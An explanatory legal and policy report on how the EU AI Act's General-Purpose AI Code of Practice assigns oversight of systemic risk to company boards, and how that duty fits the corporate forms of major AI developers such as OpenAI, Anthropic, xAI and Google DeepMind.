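# Board-Level Responsibility for AI Systemic Risk in Different Types of Company

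## What kinds of company build advanced AI models, and why does that matter for a duty placed on boards?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates artificial intelligence sold or used in the EU. Some of its rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents. The most capable of these are subject to extra duties about *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society arising from the models' capabilities. Examples include a model helping someone build a chemical weapon or escaping human control. A model's *provider* is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

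In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers meet these duties. Providers that sign it agree, among other things, to give oversight of systemic risk to a body at the top of the company, either the "management body in its supervisory function" or another suitable independent body. The quoted phrase comes from European law, but most of the companies that build the largest models are American, and several of them answer to a founder, a nonprofit or a parent company. A duty to oversee achieves little if the overseers cannot refuse the people they oversee, and whether they can depends a good deal on the form of the company.

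### Boards and company forms

A company's board of directors has ultimate legal responsibility for the company and is usually elected by its shareholders. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves strategy and large transactions, and checks how executives run the business, but leaves the daily work to them. The Code calls setting strategy and running the company the *executive function*, and overseeing those decisions the *supervisory function*. Most boards meet only a handful of times a year and depend heavily on what executives bring to them, so much of the closer scrutiny happens in small committees, such as the one that deals with the auditors. General US corporate law does not require a safety committee. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level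 AI safety committee.

In the United States and the United Kingdom, a single *unitary board* both manages and supervises the company. The chief executive and sometimes other executives sit and vote alongside outside directors, who hold no job at the company. Supervision therefore rests mostly on the outside directors, and the US stock exchanges generally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Executives can still have a lot of influence on the board. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

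In Germany, a management board runs the company, and a separate supervisory board appoints, monitors and can remove the management board's members. Nobody may sit on both. In the largest German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board. In this *two-tier* system, the phrase "management body in its supervisory function" clearly refers to the supervisory board, which has its own members and chair. On a unitary board, the same phrase describes something the whole board does part of the time, with the chief executive present.

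In a *controlled company*, one person, group or entity holds enough votes to elect the board. The simplest way to gain control is to own most of the shares, but founders more often use *dual-class shares*, where the public buys shares with one vote each and the founder holds shares with more, commonly ten. At ten votes to one, a founder can outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, has this ten-to-one structure, according to Next Wave Wire's *SpaceX IPO Filing Drops* (2026), which cites Reuters. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* reports that SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, keeps 85.1% of the votes. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its requirement for a majority of independent directors, so this support for supervision is optional in the companies where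 one holder can replace any director who objects.

A *public benefit corporation* is a US for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic has this form, and it warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon commercial opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The form does not change who elects directors, and in Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, but Delaware's attorney general announced that its directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security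 issues, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported.

A *wholly owned subsidiary* has a single shareholder, its parent company. Google, for instance, is a subsidiary of Alphabet. The parent chooses the subsidiary's directors, often from among its own executives, and can replace them at will. Under US law, those directors are generally expected to run the subsidiary for the parent's benefit. The subsidiary's board may meet all the formal requirements and still decide very little. A duty on "the board" could therefore apply to the subsidiary's board, which is closer to the model, or to the parent's board, which controls the money.

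One company can have several of these features. Anthropic has a unitary board, is a public benefit corporation and became a Nasdaq controlled company when it listed on 19 November 2026. Its control also differs from the usual founder pattern. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, while a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

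### The law behind the duty

The AI Act itself places no duty on boards. Its Article 55 sets four obligations for providers of models with systemic risk, which CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists as follows:

- evaluate the model in order to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model secure, both digitally and physically.

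Article 55 generally applies to a model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). All four obligations fall on the provider as a company, so a provider with a capable safety team could in principle comply even if its board never discussed systemic risk.

The board's role comes from the Code, which independent experts drafted in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. In that chapter, Signatories commit to allocate responsibility for systemic risk across the organisation, including responsibility for overseeing it (the next section covers the wording). According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for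 showing compliance.

Signing the Code gives a provider less legal protection than CSET suggests. CSET writes of a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a provider following the Code complies with the Act, but the Act reserves that presumption for formal European technical standards. The Commission says only that providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance". A Signatory that neglects its board duty therefore does not break the law by that alone. It does weaken the evidence it chose to offer for its compliance with Article 55, and the Commission could then ask for other evidence.

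The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that someone with authority to bind the provider, "e.g. a senior executive", must sign the Code, and does not mention a board vote. As far as the Commission is concerned, an executive may therefore commit the company to a form of board oversight that the directors never voted on. A Signatory can withdraw at any time. It can also opt out of a chapter, but it then cannot rely on the Code to show compliance on that subject. In return for adherence, the Commission says that it will focus enforcement on whether the Signatory keeps to the Code, which includes how the company allocates responsibility at the top.

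A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show that it does so by other adequate means. It reports its measures to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, and explains why they suffice. It can do this with a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the Code. Non-signers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office initially knows less about them. The board duty does not bind a non-signer, but it could still come up in a gap analysis, where a company with no board oversight of systemic risk would have to explain what serves the same purpose. This is weaker than an obligation but probably has some effect.

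### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before the rules applied into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

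The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

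Board oversight is not among those subjects. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, and some of these may have covered it. Still, no enforcement step known by early December 2026 depended on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, so there is no official interpretation of the board duty. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other civil society groups object that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. This objection applies especially to boards, because an outside evaluator can test a model, but board minutes stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for them.

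### The main developers

Of the nine developers in the table below, only Microsoft and Amazon clearly match the textbook picture of a board that answers to many scattered shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's operating company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI has not listed its shares, but its president said in November that he thought it would be ready to do so in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, so xAI is now part of another Musk company, one with outside shareholders.

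As of September 2026, the Commission's list of Signatories includes six of the nine companies without qualification, and xAI for the safety chapter only. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) confirms that Meta has not signed. The large Chinese developers have not signed either, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among them. Stock listings and mergers can quickly change who controls a company, so the table dates each entry on form and votes.

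| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the votes | Form and votes as of | Signed the safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace all directors | Late 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed | Co-founders' company has 50.1% of general votes; Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors | November 2026 | Yes |
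| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through ten-vote shares | 2025 | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | Listed US corporation | Founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority through ten-vote shares | 2025 | No |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes | Mid-2026 | Yes, and no other chapter |
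| Microsoft | Listed US corporation | No controlling shareholder | 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Listed US corporation | No controlling shareholder | 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | French simplified joint-stock company, unlisted | Founders and outside investors; no known majority holder | 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company, unlisted | Founder Liang Wenfeng | 2025 | No |

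## What does the Code of Practice ask of the management body?

The board's duty comes from Commitment 8, one of ten commitments in the safety and security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides it into three Measures. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation (Measure 8.1), to give those people adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and to promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic risk rules. The Measures mention posts found in a large company, such as chief risk officer and head of internal audit, although smaller Signatories get lighter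 arrangements.

Each Signatory's Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how the company manages systemic risk, must describe how it allocates these responsibilities. The company must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the EU market. The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a section on "risk responsibility" that developers can adapt.

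Commitment 8 does not require the board of a large developer to approve the Framework. A Framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures call for, and those procedures could require no approval above the chief executive.

### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 contains four responsibilities. The right-hand column of the table shows the arrangement that the drafters list as enough for each of them.

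| Responsibility | The work | Who holds it in the listed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing the processes and measures by which the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, running those processes and handling the response to serious incidents | Members of the management body in its executive function who also run the research or product work that creates the risk, with operational managers under them |
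| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work, which includes carrying out risk assessments | At least one member of the management body in its executive function who does not run research or product work |
| Assurance | Giving the overseers assurance about whether the processes are adequate | A party such as a head of internal audit, with the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent |

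Signatories spread these responsibilities across five levels of the organisation:

- the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body;
- the management body in its executive function;
- the relevant operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, if the company has them;
- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if the company has them.

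Under this general part of the Measure, companies decide which levels of the organisation hold which responsibilities, "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity". The glossary defines "including" as introducing the least that a term requires, so a company may add to the four responsibilities.

The oversight role covers "processes and measures", which need not include decisions about individual releases. Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, but the Code does not specify who inside the company makes that finding. The company only has to explain to the AI Office how it reached the decision. A board committee could therefore fulfil its oversight role by reviewing how the company tests its models and whether it follows its own Framework, while executives decide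 whether a particular model is safe enough to sell. A company can also give its board a vote on releases, but the Code does not require it.

### The three lines model

The scheme closely resembles the *three lines model*, a common way of dividing up risk management in banks and other large companies. The first line is the managers who run a business and manage the risks it creates. The second is specialist risk staff, who help and challenge those managers. The third is internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of the other two lines and report to the board. In the Code's terms, the first line has ownership, the second has support and monitoring, and the third provides assurance. The board, which the model calls the governing body, has oversight.

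The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. Its 2020 text shortened the older name, "three lines of defense". In July 2026, the IIA replaced its position paper on the model with a new statement. The Code's drafters finished a year earlier, so they can only have worked from the previous versions.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who would fill each role at an AI developer. Responsibility would start with a project's lead researcher or the manager of a single product, and pass up through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process, and internal audit would report to the board's audit committee. Schuett calls the arrangement for managers a "cascading responsibility structure", and the Code's drafters use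 the same phrase for the same purpose. They may have drawn on his article directly or on the same professional literature.

The Code differs from Schuett's advice on one point: it lets a company assign ownership of a risk to several "suitable members" of the management body, so a head of research and a head of product could share it. Schuett advises against splitting final ownership between two or more executives, because each may leave the risk to the other. Shared ownership suits companies where research and products are separate businesses, but it may make it harder for a board to find out who was responsible when something goes wrong.

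Schuett's argument for internal audit applies directly to the supervisory function. Because outside directors depend on what executives tell them, they need what he calls an independent ally inside the company. An auditor who reports straight to the board can tell it about a skipped safety test that the head of research would prefer not to mention. In 2022, the largest technology companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected the risks of AI to society. Medium-sized research labs, among which Schuett then counted OpenAI and DeepMind, usually had no such team. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) addresses that gap.

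There is little evidence that the model reduces risk. It is popular, and in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But he found no good study of whether it works. The closest evidence concerns only internal audit, and includes a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units there perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and risk may not have fallen as they perceived. Schuett adds that findings from other industries might not carry over to AI companies, which do much more research and whose products create broader risks.

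Critics of the model also point out that business managers are rewarded for profit and that risk staff are often too close to them. They add that risk staff may lack the expertise to challenge managers, or may see only what managers choose to show them. Lack of expertise is probably a bigger problem at an AI developer than at a bank, because few people outside the research teams know a new AI system well. Schuett thinks the model is still worth adopting, mainly because auditors would find safety practices that look good on paper but fail in use. This is plausible, but it depends on auditors who understand AI, and he describes that profession as in its infancy.

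### What "presumed to be fulfilled" means

A Signatory that adopts all four arrangements in the table gets a *presumption of fulfilment*, meaning that the AI Office starts by assuming the company has met Measure 8.1. No other Measure in the chapter has such a clause. The company still has to carry out the arrangements, but it does not have to justify them as a way to divide responsibility.

A company that adopts only three of the four arrangements has no presumption for any part of the Measure. It may still meet the Measure if it can show that it has defined responsibilities clearly and spread them across the five levels in a way that suits its structure. For example, a developer's full board might discuss systemic risk at every meeting but have no committee for it. The company can meet the general rule because the full board is a management body with a supervisory function, but it falls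 outside the presumption because the listed arrangement calls for "a specific committee" or an independent body. The company would have to explain its choice if the AI Office asked. Under Measure 10.1, Signatories should already be keeping records of the key decisions in their risk management.

The presumption has several limits even for a company that adopts the whole package:

- It covers Measure 8.1 only. The company must still meet the Measures on resources and risk culture separately.
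- It applies only if the arrangements are "appropriate for the systemic risks" of the company's models. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating those risks, so a committee that exists but never discusses them would arguably not count.
- It does not settle whether the company complies with the AI Act. The drafters state that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.
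- It may not last. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the Act, providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, known as a harmonised standard.

Lawyers generally treat a presumption as something contrary evidence can overturn. The Code does not say whether the AI Office could overturn this one, for example by showing that a committee met once a year for ten minutes, but the condition about appropriateness probably allows it to.

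The Code of Practice is stricter about the independence of the executive responsible for support and monitoring than about that of the directors on the oversight committee. The executive "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk. The Code does not specify how many members the committee needs, whether they must be independent of management, or whether any of them must understand AI. A company could therefore fill the committee with directors who owe their seats to the chief executive and still claim the presumption, provided that they sit on it in a supervisory role.

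The Code is also unclear about who can hold the assurance role. It gives "a relevant sub-committee" as an example, but then refers to the holder as "this individual". If it means a sub-committee of the board, directors would be giving assurance to their colleagues, which is hardly the independent check intended in the three lines model. Giving the role to a head of internal audit who reports to the board would avoid this problem.

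### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, signatories agree to ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks and include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Computing power is on the list because safety staff use the same chips as the researchers who train new models and the products that earn revenue. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Code asks Signatories to give evaluation teams enough computing power for long test runs and repeats, and suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A safety team without chips could not do this work, even with a large budget. Directors overseeing resources can therefore ask executives how much computing power the safety teams requested and how much they received.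 The Code sets no minimum share for safety and requires the board only to oversee the allocation, so executives may still decide it.

Measure 8.1 lets a Signatory assign oversight of systemic risk to an independent body instead of the management body, but Measure 8.2 includes no such option for oversight of resources. A company that assigns risk oversight to an outside council therefore still needs its management body to oversee the budget. This seems sensible, as a council would rarely control the money, but it splits the work. The council may conclude that a safety team is too small while the board that could enlarge it never hears about the problem. Measure 8.2 also does not specify which function of the management body must oversee resources, so a company could argue that oversight by its executives is enough.

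Only a little of Measure 8.3 is specifically about leaders. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and the measure's first example is "setting the tone" from the top, for instance by having leaders explain the Framework clearly to staff. Other examples include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. These are indicators of a healthy culture, and a company does not have to show all of them.

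### Who counts as the management body

The duty depends on the term "management body", which American company law does not use. The glossary defines it as "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law" with the power to perform both the executive and the supervisory function. Depending on national law, different people within the body or distinct parts of it may perform the two functions.

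The wording about different people fits a unitary board, and the wording about distinct parts fits a two-tier system. The latter, however, treats the management board and the supervisory board as parts of one "management body", and a German lawyer would not normally describe them that way. Banking supervisors already use the same pair of terms for banks with any board structure, as in the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on internal governance*.

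The definition looks simple, but it raises two problems when a company tries to apply it.

One difficulty is that the Code's definition counts setting strategy as executive work, while on a typical American board outside directors vote on strategy too. Suppose the board approves a plan to train a much larger model and release it within six months. Read literally, the definition makes every director who voted for the plan part of the executive function, and those directors would later supervise how executives carry out a strategy that they themselves set. On a looser reading, executives set strategy by drawing it up, and the board supervises by approving or rejecting it. This is closer to how most boards work, but the drafters did not write it into the Code. The choice of reading affects who may sit on the oversight committee, because under the literal one no outside director on a unitary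 board would be purely a supervisor.

The other problem is the Code's examples of executive members. They are "a Chief Risk Officer or a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" for support and monitoring, and a head of research or head of product for ownership. In many companies none of these people sits on a board. If the management body is only the organ that national law requires, a vice president two levels below the chief executive does not belong to it. If the chief executive is the only executive on the board, the "management body in its executive function" would then be one person. That person runs the whole business, including research and products, and so could not hold the support and monitoring role. The company could not use the presumption unless it put another executive on the board.

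This is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, because the Code's own examples would then fail in many of the companies it was written for. A broader reading would include senior executives whom the board appoints, whether or not they are directors. The chapter's recitals support this reading, because they require Signatories to interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a chief risk officer can do that without a board seat. But it has no obvious lower limit, and could include a vice president whom the chief executive can overrule or dismiss without the board knowing.

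Other European supervisors have avoided this difficulty by naming the two groups separately. *Supervisory expectations for the management body* (2025), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, refers to "executive senior management" alongside the members of the management body. The AI Office could make the same distinction without changing the Code. According to the European Commission, the office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the text at least every two years. The Commission also says that the office chairs a taskforce to help signatories apply the Code consistently.

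## Where did the drafters leave room for different company forms?

The doubt about who belongs to the management body arose during the drafting. The experts published three drafts before the final Code, and the first did not use the term. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Comparing the versions shows where the drafters deliberately left room for different company forms and where that room was probably a side effect of other changes.

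### From "board level" to "management body"

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., November 2024) dealt with boards in one sentence and executives in another. Signatories were to allocate responsibility and resources for overseeing systemic risk "at the board level (or equivalent), such as by establishing a risk committee". The phrase "or equivalent" was the only allowance for companies without an ordinary board, and the drafters did not explain what would count as equivalent. They did ask readers whether the duty should vary with "provider size or other relevant characteristics".

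A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced the board with the management body, "both in its management and supervisory functions". The drafters took the term from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. They also merged the duties of executives and boards into a single commitment to suit companies "without distinct board and executive functions". The new wording fit more than one kind of board, but American companies had to work out how the European term applied to them.

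The second draft added "potential key performance indicators", which were examples of how a company could show that it was keeping the commitment:

- A larger company would have a chief risk officer or equivalent with a well-staffed risk team. An SME would give the task to one executive.
- A larger company would have a group of supervisors, such as a risk or audit committee, with an internal audit team reporting directly to them. An SME would also choose some of its supervisors for the task, but would not need the audit team.
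- At companies of any size, the supervisors would have the information they needed, including at least everything the company documented for the AI Office.
- A regular assessment would conclude that the company had allocated responsibility and resources appropriately.

The drafters called the indicators preliminary, but some stakeholders read them as compulsory. This was an easy mistake, since other indicators in the same draft had targets such as 100%. In response, the drafters removed every indicator from the next version.

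The final Code has no equivalent of the indicator about information. That indicator would have been especially useful to outside directors at a company with a dominant chief executive, because they could have asked for whatever the regulator was entitled to see. The Code entitles the people who oversee risk only to "access to information and knowledge" that is appropriate for the risks, and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate.

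In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the four responsibilities and the presumption of fulfilment. In their notes on the changes, the drafters said that a company could, where appropriate, leave supervision to another board or council. They also asked for comments on how the commitment might still fail to account for "different organisational forms".

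The presumption did not match these notes. The general rule allowed an "appropriate independent body" to take the supervisory role, but the listed arrangement for oversight accepted only a committee of the management body. A company that relied on a council would have had to qualify for the presumption in another way or justify its choice to the AI Office.

### What changed between the third draft and the final text

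Samwald and colleagues published the final chapter in July 2025, two months after the AI Act's deadline. It has no notes explaining the changes, so readers can only infer the reasons for them. The table compares the parts that affect how well the duty fits different companies.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may oversee risk under the presumption | A specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function | The same, or "one or multiple suitable independent bodies" |
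| Lighter oversight | SMEs may use one member of that committee | SMEs and SMCs may rely "primarily" on one member of the management body in its supervisory function |
| Support and monitoring | "A member" of the management body, helped by a central risk team | "At least one member"; no mention of a central risk team |
| Internal audit | Independent of the executives and in line with industry best practice | An internal audit function "or equivalent", whose work is "appropriate" |
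| Other routes to the presumption | Two ISO standards, a US government framework or the Three Lines Model | None |
| Condition on the presumption | None | Arrangements must be appropriate for the systemic risks of the company's models |
| Definition of "management body" | "The highest or top management levels of an institution" | "A corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law" with executive and supervisory functions |

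The first row resolves the mismatch in the third draft, so a company can now give oversight to a council and still use the presumption. This is the clearest case of the drafters making room for an unusual company form.

The new definition of the management body fits boards much better than the old one, which described senior managers and hardly covered outside directors. But the drafters added "a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as an example of a member. A vice president could easily belong to the "top management levels" in the old definition, but would rarely belong to an organ appointed under national law, as the new one requires. The problem with executives without board seats therefore dates from this last revision.

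The presumption became narrower when the drafters removed the other routes to it. In the third draft, a company could qualify just by following the relevant part of one of four recognised frameworks. These were ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the IIA's Three Lines Model. Stakeholders had often asked the drafters to name such standards. The frameworks suit many kinds of organisation but have little to do with systemic risk from AI, which may be why the drafters dropped them. A reference to the Three Lines Model would also have gone out of date quickly, because the route applied only to frameworks that had not been replaced, and the IIA issued its new statement a year after the Code.

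The final text keeps only one reference to the standards, in its recitals, where Signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" as far as these cover the chapter's provisions. A company that follows ISO 31000 could still cite it, but would have to show that the standard covers each of the four responsibilities.

The change to internal audit has the largest practical effect. The third draft required an audit function "organisationally independent from the management body in its management function", meaning independent of the executives. The final wording drops this requirement, which helps a subsidiary that uses its parent's auditors or a laboratory that hires an outside firm. It also lets a company place its auditors under the executives whose work they check. The AI Office could object that such an arrangement is not "appropriate", but it can no longer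 cite an explicit rule against it.

The first draft would also have required companies to present a yearly assessment of their safety framework to "the board or equivalent". The third draft required that the management body in its supervisory function, or another independent body, receive each assessment within five business days of completion. The final chapter still requires an assessment at least every 12 months, but the measure that governs it does not require anyone to send the result to the board. Companies can choose to send it, and well-run ones would. The change matters most in companies where executives decide what directors see.

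### Who asked for more flexibility?

The best evidence that the drafters left room for different company forms is in their notes. They revised the first draft after feedback about different organisational structures, and the second after "some stakeholders" called the commitment too prescriptive. They did not name these stakeholders. They received 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

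The published responses mostly make broader requests. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked the drafters to "clearly define proportionality measures tailored for SMEs". The industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* called for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures". In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that large companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements, but added that this did not mean all was well. These comments help to explain why the drafters moved towards flexibility and lighter rules for small companies, but they do not show who wanted to let councils replace boards.

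The most detailed industry response to the third draft is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register. It names no author. Its description of how research, security and engineering teams share evaluation work in "large organizations" suggests that it came from a large provider or a group of them, but many companies would fit that description. The paper opposes compulsory outside testing, rules on evaluators' qualifications and the reporting of near misses. It also lists nine of the sixteen safety commitments as examples of lengthy and overlapping text, but it never mentions the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk.

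This silence may mean that the third draft had already met industry's main objections, or that large companies did not expect the duty to require much change because most already had board committees and risk officers. Either way, pressure from this paper cannot explain why the drafters loosened the commitment further between March and July.

The paper may have affected boards indirectly, however. It recommended removing the assessments that companies would carry out for each new model and moving the useful parts into other commitments. The final Code does something similar, replacing the separate commitment with a single assessment of the safety framework. The rule about sending assessments to the board disappeared with that commitment. The paper did not recommend dropping the rule, and the drafters may have lost it while shortening the text.

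### How far do the flexible clauses reach?

Several clauses in the final text allow a company to adapt the duty:

- **Allocation "as suitable".** Companies may fit the division of responsibilities to their own structure, but they cannot leave out the top levels. Internal and external assurance providers need a role only "if available", and this exception does not extend to supervisors or executives. Every Signatory therefore needs someone who supervises and someone who manages.
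- **"At least one member".** Two or more executives may share support and monitoring, for example one for security and one for biological risks. This suits a group with several research units, but nobody needs to have a view of the whole.
- **"Or equivalent".** An outside firm or a parent company's auditors can probably stand in for an internal audit team.
- **Alternative means.** In the recitals, Signatories recognise that a provider may use other methods if it can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" with greater efficiency. This is hard to show for a board structure. Serious incidents are rare, and a company without one may have had good oversight or good luck.

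Two further clauses, on independent bodies and on small companies, could change the duty much more.

### The "suitable independent body"

The alternative to the management body must be "suitable" and "independent". The Code defines neither word, but its definition of "appropriate" requires a thing to be both suitable and necessary. The drafters replaced "appropriate independent body" with "suitable independent body" in the final text, so a company probably only has to show that a council can do the job, not that it needed a council instead of a board committee.

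Independence is harder to interpret, because the Code does not specify of whom the body must be independent. The glossary defines only "independent external", a phrase it uses for outside evaluators. Such a person or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must be free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions. There are at least three ways to read "independent" without "external":

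1. **Independent of the executives.** The body takes the place of supervisors, whose work is to oversee executive decisions, so it must at least be free of the people it oversees. A council that the chief executive appoints and can dissolve would fail.
2. **Independent of the company.** The body would have to meet the same standard as an outside evaluator. A council whose members receive their pay from the company might fail, however secure their positions.
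3. **Independent of whoever controls the company.** The body would also have to be free of a founder, parent company or majority shareholder who can replace the board.

The first reading is the most likely. The drafters wrote "independent external" where they wanted complete separation from the company, and they left out "external" here. In the third draft's rule on internal audit, they also described independence as independence from the executives. The second reading would also lead to an odd result, because the company pays its directors too, and the Code accepts a committee of directors.

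The third reading has little support in the text. Even the strict definition covers only dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries and its associates, not on its owners. A founder could pay for a council personally, choose its members and still argue that it did not depend on the company. The best counterargument is that companies must interpret every Measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a council that cannot contradict a founder who also runs the company does little for that aim. Whether a nonprofit's safety committee or a trust would qualify depends on the same question, and on what powers it has.

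The Code does not list any powers for the oversight body, which need not be able to delay a release, dismiss an executive or publish its views. Measure 8.2 entitles it to appropriate resources and information because it holds one of the four responsibilities. A company can also give oversight to a council while its auditor reports to the board, since the Code accepts either as the recipient of assurance. The council would then supervise the company's safety processes without necessarily hearing from the auditor who checks them.

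The words "one or multiple" would let a company have one council for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, each with real expertise. But the Code does not require either council, or the board, to consider the risks together. A decision to release a model usually involves all the risks at once, so dividing the work this way could leave the overall judgement to the executives.

### Relief for smaller companies

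Under the presumption, SMEs and SMCs can use simpler arrangements. One member of the management body in its supervisory function may take primary responsibility for oversight. At least one executive must support and monitor risk management. The supervisors, rather than an internal auditor, periodically assess the company's processes, for example by approving its framework assessment.

The final chapter does not define SMEs or SMCs. The third draft defined an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover under €50 million or a balance sheet under €43 million. It added that a company belonging to a larger group may have to count the group's figures too. If the AI Office applies the same thresholds, it could classify some companies in surprising ways.

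A laboratory with 120 staff, almost no sales and €2 billion from investors, which it spends on training one of the world's most capable models, would still be an SME unless it belonged to a group whose figures took it over the thresholds. Its balance sheet is far above the limit, but it only has to meet one of the two financial tests, and its turnover is below €50 million. The drafters justified the relief by saying that small companies and start-ups had "fewer financial resources than those at the frontier", which is untrue of this laboratory.

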